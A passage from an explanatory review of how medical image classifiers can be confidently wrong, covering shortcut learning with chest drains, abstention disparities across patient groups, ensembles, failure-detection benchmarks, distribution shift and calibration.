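That changes in an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet. If the prevalence is still 5% and the lung sign is as informative as before, the correct odds for a patient with the sign are (0.05 / 0.95) × 3 = 0.158, a probability of 13.6%. The network still gives 3.2% because it treats the missing drain as evidence against pneumothorax. With the correct probability, its confidence in "no pneumothorax" would be 86.4%, and the hospital's rule would send the scan to a radiologist. Because the shortcut raises that confidence to 96.8%, nobody checks the scan.

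Real networks don't learn such proportions exactly, and many are also overconfident. The example shows that silent failures can occur without overconfidence, but not how common they are.

### What abstention does for the worst-served group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, worked out when abstention helps a group of patients. They give each prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the class it predicts, so it is zero when p is 50% and 1.70 when p is 96.8%. In the example above, the model gives the wrong class a probability of 96.8% for an untreated patient with the lung sign, so that patient's margin is −1.70.

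With a confidence threshold of t, the model abstains when the margin lies between −t and t. If F(t) is the share of predictions with a margin of t or less, then 1 − F(t) is the share that the model answers correctly and F(−t) is the share that it answers wrongly. Its accuracy on the cases it answers is

A(t) = (1 − F(t)) / (F(−t) + 1 − F(t))

A small rise in the confidence threshold improves accuracy if it removes a larger fraction of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones.

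Proposition 1 in the paper applies when the distribution of margins is symmetric around its mean and left-log-concave, which means that the logarithm of F never curves upwards to the left of the mean. Normal distributions meet this condition, and so do equal mixtures of two normal distributions with the same spread. Under these conditions, A(t) rises steadily with the threshold if the model is right at least half the time when it never abstains, and falls steadily if the model is right less than half the time.

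The proof compares the two tails of the distribution. When the mean margin is positive, the wrong answers beyond −t lie further from the mean than the right answers beyond t. In a left-log-concave distribution, a small increase in t removes a larger fraction of the answers left in the more distant tail, so the wrong answers disappear faster. When the mean is negative, the right answers are in the more distant tail and disappear faster.

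Two normal distributions with a variance of 1 illustrate this:

| | Mean margin 1 | Mean margin −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no abstention | 84.1% | 38.2% |
| Accuracy at threshold 1 | 95.6% | 28.6% |
| Coverage at threshold 1 | 52.3% | 33.9% |

If 90% of patients belong to the first distribution and 10% to the second, abstention raises overall accuracy from 79.5% to 91.1%, but it also raises the smaller group's share of all errors from 30% to 54%. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that abstention was working.

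Raising the threshold can only remove answers, so abstention does not create errors even though accuracy falls. In the smaller group, wrong answers fall from 62 to 24 per 100 patients, and 66 patients go to a radiologist. Those 66 may well be better off. But the remaining answers are less reliable as a group than the original set, and nothing marks them as doubtful.

When every patient has the disease, accuracy equals sensitivity. The proposition therefore suggests that abstention will improve accuracy on untreated pneumothoraces if the model already detects more than half of them and the distribution of margins has the right shape.

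### The test on chest radiographs

Jones and colleagues tested the theory on five datasets, each with a known shortcut. In one of them, a version of CheXpert called CheXpert-device, the task is to detect a pleural effusion. The shortcut is the presence of any support device, such as the chest drains doctors often use to treat effusions. The researchers selected the training images so that the device label matched the effusion label in 90% of them. Only 5,467 of the 112,100 training images showed an effusion without a device, and the classifiers tended to be least accurate on this group.

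As the model abstained more, its average accuracy rose. Accuracy in the worst group started above 50% with no abstention, rose, and then fell. Proposition 1 does not predict this pattern because the group's margins were asymmetric, with a longer tail on the side of confident errors. The estimates at low coverage are also noisy, since few predictions remain.

The clearest steady decline in accuracy came when a model had to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities and the shortcut was the person's sex. Blond men were the smallest group in training and usually the one with the lowest accuracy. The model was right less than half the time on its worst group, and became less accurate on that group as it abstained more. In a language task, abstention helped every group, but unequally. When the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from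 77% to 95% in the second worst.

To measure such inequality, the researchers compared each model with a group-agnostic reference. At every threshold, the reference keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the model, but draws them at random, regardless of group. In the example with two normal distributions, the reference would raise the smaller group's accuracy from 38% to 62%, whereas actual abstention lowers it to 29%. On CheXpert-device, the model did worse than its reference in the worst group at every threshold.

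The paper also proves that matching the reference is difficult. Suppose a model's error rate is 40% in the worst group and 10% in everyone else. To match the reference at every threshold, the model must have at least four times as high a concentration of predictions near zero confidence in the worst group as in everyone else. It would need low confidence where it is often wrong, and a shortcut tends to prevent that.

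Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs each image through the network several times (ten in this case) while randomly switching off some of its units. A prediction counts as confident if the outputs barely change between runs. The results were similar but slightly worse, and the worst group in CheXpert-device gained much less from abstention. This makes sense if the network has learned to rely on devices, because all ten runs use nearly the same network.

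The CheXpert-device results are direct evidence that a confidence threshold can work poorly for patients who lack a treatment device. But the researchers deliberately strengthened the shortcut, and "support device" covers much more than chest drains, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in an ordinary hospital. Abstention worked far better on models trained to perform equally well in every group, but that training requires group labels for the images.

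### Novelty detectors and ordinary images

A novelty detector flags images that differ from the training data. It might flag a scan from an unfamiliar machine, but a radiograph of an untreated pneumothorax differs little from the training data. In the invented population, 91,250 of the 100,000 radiographs have no drain, so the absence of a drain is ordinary. Only the combination of a collapsed lung and no drain is unusual, and to detect that combination, the detector would first have to detect the collapsed lung.

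A related problem arises in remote dermatology, where patients may send several photographs of the same complaint. A model may classify one correctly and another wrongly because the lighting or angle differs. Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Picking the Right Image to Classify* that a novelty detector would not flag the misclassified photographs, because they are normal clinical images. They tested whether other signals could identify the photograph that a model would classify correctly.

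The experiments used six datasets and nine existing networks. Each network converts a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the image, and a simple classifier makes a diagnosis from the embedding. Choosing a correctly classified photograph whenever one existed would have raised the F1 score by about 20 percentage points compared with choosing one at random.

| How the photograph was chosen | Average gain in F1 over a random choice |
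|---|---|
| Most typical embedding length | 0.3 points |
| Closest to the average for the predicted class | 2.4 points |
| Highest softmax confidence | 3.7 points |
| Confidence and closeness combined | 4.4 points |
| A correct photograph whenever one exists | 19.6 points |

When a patient had both correctly and wrongly classified photographs, the classifier's confidence separated the two with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.70. Embedding length, a simple measure of how typical an image is, did no better than chance.

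Closeness to the predicted class was more useful in one dataset, which paired an ordinary photograph of each lesion with a dermoscopic one. It gained 7.1 points there, compared with 4.5 for confidence. Measures of typicality may therefore help when the images are of different types, but they are weak when all the images are ordinary photographs. The study did not test known shortcuts such as ink, so it supports the argument about untreated pneumothoraces only by analogy.

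### Details that never reach the confidence score

Many developers now build classifiers on foundation models, large networks that other teams have trained on huge image collections. They often leave the foundation model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its embeddings. If an embedding has lost the signs of a disease, neither the classifier's prediction nor its confidence can reflect them.

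In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five such models. They added tiny marks, blurs and textures to half the radiographs in a set, then trained a linear classifier to identify the altered images from their embeddings. One alteration was a fine texture that resembled lung scarring and covered about 0.1% of the image. The AUC for detecting it was between 0.50 and 0.53, at or just above chance.

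The models did initially capture the texture. Each model produces a separate list of numbers for every small patch, then combines these into a single embedding for the whole image. Using only the patches that contained the alteration gave an AUC close to 1, but most of the information disappeared when the model combined the patches. Larger alterations survived better, and two of the models could detect some of the bigger blurred areas with AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.8.

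The same weakness appeared with real lesions. A classifier using embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on radiographs, detected large lung nodules with an AUC of 0.854 and small ones with an AUC of 0.611. Of the 15 combinations of five models and three lesion types, 14 did better on large lesions than on small ones, although some of the groups were very small. When the researchers used only the patches inside a box radiologists had drawn around the lesion, every combination reached an AUC of at least 0.899, but in practice nobody would know where to draw the box before finding the lesion.

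If a nodule barely changes an image's embedding, a patient with the nodule and a similar healthy patient will have nearly identical embeddings. The classifier will then give both almost the same prediction with almost the same confidence. Novelty scores calculated from the embedding can't reliably distinguish the two patients either, and neither can an ensemble of classifiers that all use it.

Muthyala and colleagues measured AUC, not confidence, and an AUC of 0.611 means some information about small nodules remained. A more flexible classifier might recover more of it than a linear one. They did not test pneumothorax, but they cite work in which foundation models relied on chest tubes to classify it. The models may have done so because the summary preserves a large, bright tube better than the thin edge of a collapsed lung.

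### A label set without "none of these"

A classifier can also be confidently wrong because none of its labels fits the image. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the network's raw outputs. Outputs of 1, 5, 1 and 0 for four classes give the second class a probability of 96%. Subtracting 10 from each output, to get −9, −5, −9 and −10, leaves that probability unchanged. The second class can therefore get 96% even if it fits the image poorly, as long as the other three fit much worse.

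In *A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined this problem at a hospital in Daejeon, South Korea, in a phone application that assesses pressure ulcers, which are skin injuries caused by prolonged pressure. One network finds possible ulcers in a photograph, and a second assigns each to one of four stages. The second network has no label for healthy skin, so it must give every false detection a stage.

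The researchers tested the application on 1,138 images labelled as normal skin, which came from 347 original photographs. It reported at least one ulcer in 269 of the images (23.6%), with 345 false detections in total. Its average confidence in the stage it assigned was 80%. Confidence was above 90% for 44.1% of the false detections and above 99% for 16.2%. The network assigned 151 of the 345 false detections to Stage 3, a severe injury.

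Confidence in the stage was a poor guide to whether an ulcer existed. It separated real ulcers from false detections with an AUC of 0.739. A confidence threshold that kept at least 95% of the real ulcers would also have kept about 70% of the false detections.

The team also tested a classifier that decides whether a detection is an ulcer before the application assigns a stage. Its training images included false detections. It reached an AUC of 0.979 and reduced the number of normal images in which the application reported an ulcer from 269 to 54. In the main test set, it rejected one of the 107 real ulcers that the application had found.

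These results probably overstate how well the additional classifier works. The test photographs of real ulcers had already been used to train the ulcer detector. They also came from the hospital, while the photographs of normal skin came from a public dataset. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier might be using differences between the two sources, the same problem that affected the early COVID-19 detectors.

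The additional classifier also made confident errors. In an earlier, larger version of the test set, it rejected two real ulcers with scores of 0.05 and 0.07, far below its threshold of 0.70. Sending only borderline scores to a nurse would not have caught either error. In a test on diabetic foot ulcers, a different condition, it accepted 122 of 147. The staging network then assigned these wounds a pressure ulcer stage with an average confidence of 90.5%.

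### When disagreement gives a warning

An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose predictions developers combine, usually by averaging. Suppose three networks estimate the probability of pneumothorax at 3%, 2% and 85% for a patient with a collapsed lung. The average is 30%, so the ensemble predicts "no pneumothorax", but with only 70% confidence. If clinicians review every scan with confidence below 90%, they will check this one. If the three estimates are 3%, 2% and 4%, the average is 3%, the confidence is 97%, and nobody checks the scan. An ensemble can therefore expose a shortcut only if some of its members do not rely on it.

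In the invented population, all the networks would rely on the shortcut. The correct probability for a patient with the lung sign and no drain is 3.2%, so every network that learned the training population perfectly would give that answer, and training more networks on the same data would not help.

Real models also tend to share weaknesses. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) sorts images into groups that appear to share a shortcut and ranks them by their risk of error. The researchers then checked where independently trained models made errors. On CheXpert, the riskiest fifth of the images contained 57% of a vision transformer's errors and 40% of a convolutional network's, compared with the 20% expected if errors were spread evenly. This suggests that the models fail on similar kinds of image, but it does not prove that they make the same confident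 mistake on the same patient.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why models sometimes share an error and sometimes do not. Some failures are structural, meaning the training data lead every model to the same flawed solution. The paper's example is a skin cancer classifier that relies on surgical ink. Others arise from underspecification, when the training data allow several solutions that score equally well on ordinary tests. Chance details of training, such as the random starting weights, then determine which solution a model learns.

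D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to assess diabetic eye disease and ten to classify skin conditions. The networks in each set differed only in the random starting values for the final stage of training, and they performed about equally well on ordinary test images. But the eye networks' results diverged on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data, and the skin networks' results diverged between skin types. In tests of image classifiers, the researchers also found that pairs of models disagreed more often on images that differed from the training data.

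Ensembles can sometimes detect shortcut errors. If only some models have learned the shortcut, their disagreement can warn of an error even when each model is confident. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) shows this with ensembles of three networks and simple images of digits. When the shortcut matched the label perfectly in training, the networks were fully confident but disagreed on almost every test image. This happened only when the shortcut was strong. With a perfect shortcut, a network can fit the training data equally well using either the shortcut or the real sign. With a weaker one, the best solution may combine the two, and all the networks may learn it.

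*FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) also found that ensemble members disagreed most on the groups where individual models performed worst. Combining the members improved results for these groups more than for others. The paper concluded that the individual models' errors on these groups did not come from a systemic failure.

Developers can also train an ensemble's members to disagree. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) rewarded members for giving different answers on unlabelled images that broke the usual link between the shortcut and the label. Some members then relied on other features, but average accuracy on ordinary images was lower when the members disagreed more.

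None of these studies measured how much ensemble members disagree on untreated pneumothoraces. Drains are an imperfect but informative clue in the training data, so they probably resemble D'Amour and colleagues' ink example more than the perfect shortcut in the digit experiment. If so, an ensemble trained in the usual way might agree on the wrong answer. A developer could check this by comparing the members' predictions on radiographs of pneumothoraces without drains, but would first need to label those cases.

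## Benchmarks of confidence-based failure detection

To test whether confidence scores catch errors, researchers run a classifier on images with known labels and check whether its wrong answers get lower confidence than its right ones. Three large benchmarks since 2022, two of them on medical images, have compared many confidence scores this way. The more elaborate scores were at best slightly better than plain softmax confidence, and none was reliable in every setting. The benchmarks provide less evidence about shortcuts, because they did not label the patients whom a shortcut would cause the classifier to misclassify.

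### A five-case example

Suppose a classifier assesses five chest radiographs and gets three right. The table lists them from most to least confident. In each row, the model answers that case and every case above it, and a radiologist reads the rest.

| Radiograph | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| B | 97% | Wrong | 40% | 50% |
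| C | 90% | Right | 60% | 33% |
| D | 75% | Right | 80% | 25% |
| E | 60% | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against coverage. AURC, the area under that curve, is roughly the average of the five error rates, which here is 30%. (Benchmark software draws straight lines between the points, so its result for so few cases would be a little different.)

If the confidence for B had been 65%, both errors would be at the bottom of the table and AURC would be 13%, the lowest possible value for a classifier that gets two of these five cases wrong. With both errors at the top, AURC would be 71%. Random confidence scores would give 40% on average, the same as the classifier's overall error rate. A low AURC therefore requires few errors, a good ranking of those errors, or both.

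The error-detection AUC measures only how confidence ranks the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has six such pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in four, so the AUC is 0.67.

Researchers disagree about which measure makes the fairer comparison. Bernhardt and colleagues avoided AURC because an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its AURC can be lower even if its confidence scores are no better at picking out its errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends AURC because some methods change how the classifier learns. If a method makes the classifier worse by adding errors that are easy to detect, its error-detection AUC goes up. AURC is closer to what a hospital needs to know, which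 is how many errors will get through, while the error-detection AUC is more useful for testing how well a confidence score picks out errors.

### Why good calibration is not enough

A poorly calibrated model can still rank its errors well, as the earlier pair of hypothetical models showed. Perfect calibration, in turn, doesn't guarantee any ability to rank errors. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 radiographs correctly and gives every prediction a confidence of 80%. Its calibration is perfect, but its error-detection AUC is 0.5 and its AURC is 20%, no better than random.

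*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains why correcting a model's probabilities after training does little to improve failure detection. If a correction keeps the scores in the same order, the model will accept the same cases at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, can reorder cases when there are more than two classes, but only slightly. A substantially better ranking needs more information about each image, such as how much several networks disagree about it. In tests on everyday photographs, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the ranking, while ensembles of five networks improved both.

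Confidence scores can rank errors well overall even when a classifier makes dangerous errors with high confidence. In the earlier invented example, the perfectly calibrated network missed all 1,000 untreated pneumothoraces with at least 96.8% confidence. Yet its error-detection AUC is 0.88, and its AURC is about 0.8%, compared with 3.6% for random confidence scores. These figures look good because most of the network's errors were in patients with drains, where its confidence was low. A benchmark would reveal the failure only if it reported results for patients with untreated pneumothoraces separately.

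### The main confidence scores

The benchmarks compare several families of methods:

| Method | How it scores confidence | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Uses the probability of the predicted class | Nothing extra |
| Entropy | Measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes, −Σ pₖ log pₖ; a wider spread means less confidence | Nothing extra |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Averages the outputs of several runs with random units switched off, or measures how much they vary | A network with dropout, and several runs per image |
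| Ensemble | Averages the probabilities from separately trained networks | Training and running several networks |
| ConfidNet | Uses a second network to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class | Training the second network |
| DeepGamblers | Adds an "abstain" output to the classifier, which works like a gambler's option to hold back part of a stake | A special training procedure |
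| Feature distance | Compares the image's embedding with those of training images | Stored embeddings from the training set |

TrustScore, a feature-distance method, divides an image's distance to the nearest training image of any other class by its distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class. A high ratio means the image is much closer to the predicted class than to any other.

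### Errors on familiar data

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. The tasks were to classify colon tissue, kidney cells, organs on abdominal CT, pneumonia on chest radiographs, tumours on breast ultrasound and diabetic eye disease. They trained all the main models with dropout, including those whose scores did not use it, so that no method would benefit just from a better-trained classifier.

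Error-detection AUC was above 0.75 on every dataset, so confidence scores contain useful information about errors. But even with a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of correct predictions, the share of errors that went undetected was still very high on most datasets.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that no score consistently beat softmax confidence. TrustScore did well on some datasets but much worse on kidney cells and pneumonia, where the classes overlapped more in the embeddings. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate without consistently improving the ranking of their errors. Rabanser and Papernot got a different result for ensembles, perhaps because Bernhardt and colleagues combined three networks instead of five and used medical images. The two teams also used different measures.

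The benchmark has no subgroups defined by a shortcut. For pneumonia and breast tumours, the test images were sampled at random from the same collection as the training images, so any shortcut learned in training would have worked on them too. The results therefore do not show whether confidence falls when a shortcut misleads the classifier.

### A hospital missing from the training data

Jaeger and colleagues tested confidence scores from four research fields whose methods had rarely been compared. Five of their six main datasets contain images of non-medical subjects, such as animals and house numbers. The sixth, CAMELYON, contains images of tissue that may show cancer, and its test set includes images from a hospital that supplied no training data.

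| Network and confidence score | AURC, familiar hospitals | AURC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, softmax | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Convolutional network, dropout | 0.7% | 15.1% |
| Convolutional network, ConfidNet | 0.5% | 13.2% |
| Convolutional network, DeepGamblers | 0.4% | 21.8% |
| Vision transformer, softmax | 0.009% | 6.3% |
| Vision transformer, dropout | 0.005% | 30.4% |

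DeepGamblers had the lowest AURC of the convolutional methods at the familiar hospitals and the highest of the four shown here at the new one. Dropout slightly improved the vision transformer on familiar data but made it almost five times worse than softmax at the new hospital. A developer who chose a confidence score based on internal tests would have chosen wrongly in both cases. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the researchers averaged ten runs for the convolutional network.

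ConfidNet beat softmax at the familiar and the new hospital, but it did much worse on wildlife photographs, with an AURC of 14.3% compared with 6.2%. Across all the datasets, softmax confidence, with or without dropout, was the best or nearly the best score, except when the images belonged to classes missing from the training data.

AURC cannot show how much of the rise at the new hospital came from extra errors and how much from a worse ranking. Rabanser and Papernot's analysis helps to separate the two. They compare a classifier with an ideal version that makes the same errors but always ranks them last. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the ideal version's accuracy at coverage c is

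1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

In the five-case example, a is 60%, so the ideal version would make no errors up to 60% coverage and be 75% accurate at 80% coverage. The excess AURC is the gap between the ideal and actual accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage. In the example it is about 17 percentage points, the difference between the actual average error rate of 30% and the ideal one of 13%.

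On the same tissue images, Rabanser and Papernot found that this gap widened at the new hospital. This suggests that abstention became less effective at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the evidence is not conclusive. The gap also tends to grow when a classifier makes more errors, even if it ranks right answers above wrong ones equally well.

CAMELYON is more relevant to shortcut learning than a random test set because some shortcuts can fail when the hospital changes. But neither team identified a shortcut or reported results for images without one, so the drop could have other causes.

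Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding error can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. At the precision computers usually use, several very high confidences can all round to exactly 1, which erases their order. On one set of everyday photographs, using more precise numbers raised a vision transformer's error-detection AUC from 0.86 to 0.95.

### Four kinds of medical image under shift

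Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, brought this approach to medical imaging. They used four types of image: chest radiographs from CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR; dermoscopic images from four public collections; microscope images of cells; and CT images of lung nodules. They then tested the classifiers under three kinds of distribution shift:

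- Corruption shift: the researchers changed the brightness of the images, blurred or distorted them, or added noise.
- Acquisition shift: the test images came from a clinic, collection or laboratory batch that the researchers had left out of training.
- Manifestation shift: the test images showed a form of the disease, or of a harmless condition, that the researchers had left out of training.

The table gives the AURC for softmax confidence, in percent.

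| Images | No shift | Corruption | Acquisition | Manifestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |
| Dermoscopy | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | Not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.69 | 8.18 | Not tested | 12.1 |

For chest radiographs, the acquisition figure is the average of two tests, one on ChestX-ray14 and one on CheXpert, each with a classifier trained on the other collections. The rise from 15.3 to 23.1 means that the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of abstention, was about 50% higher.

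The dermoscopy result is far more extreme. The researchers trained a classifier to separate benign from malignant lesions, but left benign keratosis-like lesions and malignant actinic keratoses out of the training data. On these lesions, the average error rate among accepted answers was 49.3%, close to chance. The choice of confidence score made little difference, with AURCs from 45.5 to 51.1. Many of the new benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data.

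The very low AURC for dermoscopy without a shift could also be misleading, because AURC weights missed cancers and false alarms equally. If only 2% of the lesions in a test set were malignant, a classifier that called every lesion benign would have an AURC of about 2% even with random confidence scores.

Averaging softmax probabilities over several dropout runs gave the best results overall, but the improvement was small. On chest radiographs, it lowered AURC from 15.3 to 14.9 without a shift and from 23.1 to 22.1 under acquisition shift. On corrupted microscope images, AURC rose from 55.6 to 56.5. On dermoscopic images, all four figures were identical with and without dropout, which suggests that dropout hardly changed that network's outputs.

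Averages also hid opposite effects within the same kind of shift. Dropout improved results on brightened chest radiographs but worsened them on darkened ones. A method that trains the classifier to produce its own confidence score did best on dermoscopic images from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center but poorly on those from a hospital in Barcelona. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can reliably prevent silent failures, and that the resulting systems are not safe enough for high-stakes medical use.

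They also built SF-Visuals, a tool that groups images by their features inside the network and displays the most confident errors. It showed that some malignant lesions from New York were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. Their features resembled those of typical benign lesions, and the network misclassified them with high confidence.

The manifestation tests come closest to hidden stratification because the unseen lesion types are subgroups within the labels "benign" and "malignant". But these types were absent from training, whereas pneumothoraces without drains are usually present but less common. The researchers also defined the subgroups by the appearance of the disease rather than by whether a shortcut was present, and they did not separate the chest radiographs by drains, markers or other devices. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that confidence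 can fail on an unfamiliar subgroup, but only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

### Radiographs that change when rotated

Developers could also look for risky cases without using the classifier's confidence. In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) rotated each radiograph by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions. They measured how far each rotation moved the image's embedding and added up the four distances. A high total means the network's representation of the image is unstable.

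They divided 42,918 test images from MIMIC-CXR into four groups by this score and tested three networks on four conditions, including pneumothorax. In the least stable group, sensitivity was about 20 to 30 percentage points lower than in the more stable groups, but average confidence was highest. For pneumothorax, one network's average confidence rose from 77% in the most stable group to 90% in the least stable.

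This may not be a silent failure, although it looks like one at first. Nearly all of the extra confidence was on images without a pneumothorax, where average confidence rose from 77% to 90%. On images with one, it fell slightly, from 82% to 78%. The AUC for pneumothorax was also highest in the least stable group, at 0.89, compared with 0.84 in the most stable group after the researchers matched how common the condition was.

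These results suggest that the networks ranked patients well within the least stable group but gave its diseased patients scores that were too low for the shared threshold. A lower threshold for that group might find many of them. Referring the whole group to radiologists would also send them many patients the networks had classified correctly. Shu and colleagues did not report confidence for the missed cases separately or test whether their score detects individual errors better than softmax confidence.

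The researchers did not check the groups for drains or other shortcuts, but they found that patients in the least stable group were on average 11 years younger than those in the most stable group and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. Rotation may therefore help locate a hidden subgroup, even if it cannot explain why the classifier does badly there.

### Distance from typical images

CANARY, a method from October 2026, combines softmax confidence with feature distance. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) motivate it by noting that softmax confidence reduces all of a network's features to one number. In a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes in 767 independent directions barely affect that number, yet some of these changes might reveal an error.

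CANARY first removes the 512 directions in which the training images vary most, because softmax confidence already reflects most of the information they contain about the classes. In what remains, it measures the distance from the new image to the hundredth-nearest training image that the network correctly assigned to the predicted class. It then converts this distance and the softmax confidence into scores between 0 and 1, by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images. The final score is

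S = w ln(m) + (1 − w) ln(r)

where m is the score from softmax confidence, r is the score from distance, and w is a weight chosen on validation data.

Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 sets of altered or unusual everyday photographs, for 385 combinations. Measured by excess AURC, CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of them and was very slightly worse in the other three. The gains were also small, with the average error-detection AUC rising from 0.832 to 0.841 for one of the weaker networks and from 0.854 to 0.855 for a stronger one.

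The researchers leave medical imaging to future work and do not report results for groups defined by a known shortcut. They also acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error when an image looks typical of the wrong class, as the misclassified lesions from New York did. CANARY might also miss an untreated pneumothorax, as a novelty detector might.

### Better results from dropout

Two studies from 2026 found that dropout gave useful warnings, though one also found a serious gap. In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) studied two networks that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. They ran each scan 20 times with dropout and measured the uncertainty at every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. For both networks, a wrongly labelled voxel had higher uncertainty than a correctly labelled one about 97% of the time.

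Uncertainty also helped identify the patients whose scans most needed checking. The researchers compared each network's outlines of the whole tumour with an expert's, using the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. With one network, the median score was 0.835 in the most uncertain quarter of patients and 0.925 in the least uncertain quarter.

The other network's uncertainty about the enhancing tumour was close to zero, even in patients whose enhancing tumour the network had outlined badly. This is the part that lights up after an injection of contrast agent, and Wong and colleagues consider it the most clinically critical. The network's average Dice score there was 0.714, compared with 0.918 for the first network. This weakness has no known link to a shortcut, but it shows how good average error detection can hide a failure in a critical area.

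The most encouraging result comes from a July 2026 study, *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues trained a classifier on 137,593 chest radiographs to recognize eight findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. They ran each image through the classifier 30 times with dropout and measured how much the predictions varied. This variation is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more or better data. As expected, it was lower in models trained on more data, and it rose when a model began to overfit, fitting its training images at the expense of new ones.

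Confidence alone detected the classifier's errors with an AUC of 0.74. Using dropout uncertainty together with confidence, rather than in place of it, raised the AUC to 0.77, and the margin of error for this gain did not include zero. The gain is modest but more certain than many in the benchmarks.

Hauke and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could use this information. The agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had to accept each of the classifier's findings or escalate it, for example by asking for a radiologist's opinion or another scan. In one condition it received the raw predictions and uncertainty values. In another it received a simple flag for each finding, which a small statistical model had calculated from the same information.

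The agent escalated 63% of the classifier's errors with the raw numbers and 79% with the flag. In the more uncertain half of findings, the share in which the agent accepted a wrong answer fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

Because the agent had the same information in both conditions, that fall shows only the value of presenting the uncertainty clearly. The flag also made the agent more cautious, so it escalated 84% of the uncertain findings, up from 66%, which would mean more work for clinicians. Extra caution does not explain the whole improvement, because the figures imply that the error rate among the uncertain findings it accepted also fell, from about 25% to 17%.

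The study used 500 cases from one hospital's collection and one language model, and no clinicians assessed the agent's decisions. Pneumothorax was not among the eight findings, and the researchers did not report results separately for patients with and without drains or other devices. The improvement could come entirely from errors on blurred, ambiguous or unusual images, where repeated runs are likely to disagree, rather than from errors caused by a shortcut.

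## Calibration at hospitals the model has not seen

A rule that sends every prediction below 90% confidence to a radiologist protects patients at two hospitals equally only if a prediction made with 90% confidence is equally likely to be correct at both. Often it isn't, as Zech and colleagues found when they tested their Mount Sinai pneumonia network on NIH patients. Hospitals can adjust a model's probabilities to suit their own patients, but the right adjustment depends on how the hospital differs from those in the training data.

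### Measuring and adjusting calibration

A reliability diagram compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. Researchers group patients with similar predictions, then plot the share of each group that has the disease against the group's average prediction. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the predictions are too high, as in this invented example of 1,000 patients:

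| Average predicted probability | Patients | Share with the disease | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 3% | 2 points |
| 40% | 150 | 20% | 20 points |
| 90% | 50 | 60% | 30 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of patients in group b, N is the total, p_b is the average prediction and o_b is the share with the disease. The example gives 6.1 percentage points, or 0.061. Many researchers instead compare the model's confidence in its predicted class with how often that prediction is correct.

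ECE can be low even when the most important predictions are far off. In the example, the gap is 30 points among the patients most likely to be ill, but they are only 5% of the total. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) supplements ECE with reliability diagrams, which show the whole range of confidence. But a diagram can also hide errors that cancel out. In an earlier example, a prediction of 10% is too low for emergency patients and too high for everyone else, yet it can still be right on average and give an ECE of zero.

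In temperature scaling, developers divide the network's raw outputs by a constant T before applying the softmax. They choose the T that gives the best-calibrated probabilities on a set of labelled images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method for neural networks, found it simple, fast and often more effective than the alternatives. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), the best T is typically above 1 because networks tend to be overconfident.

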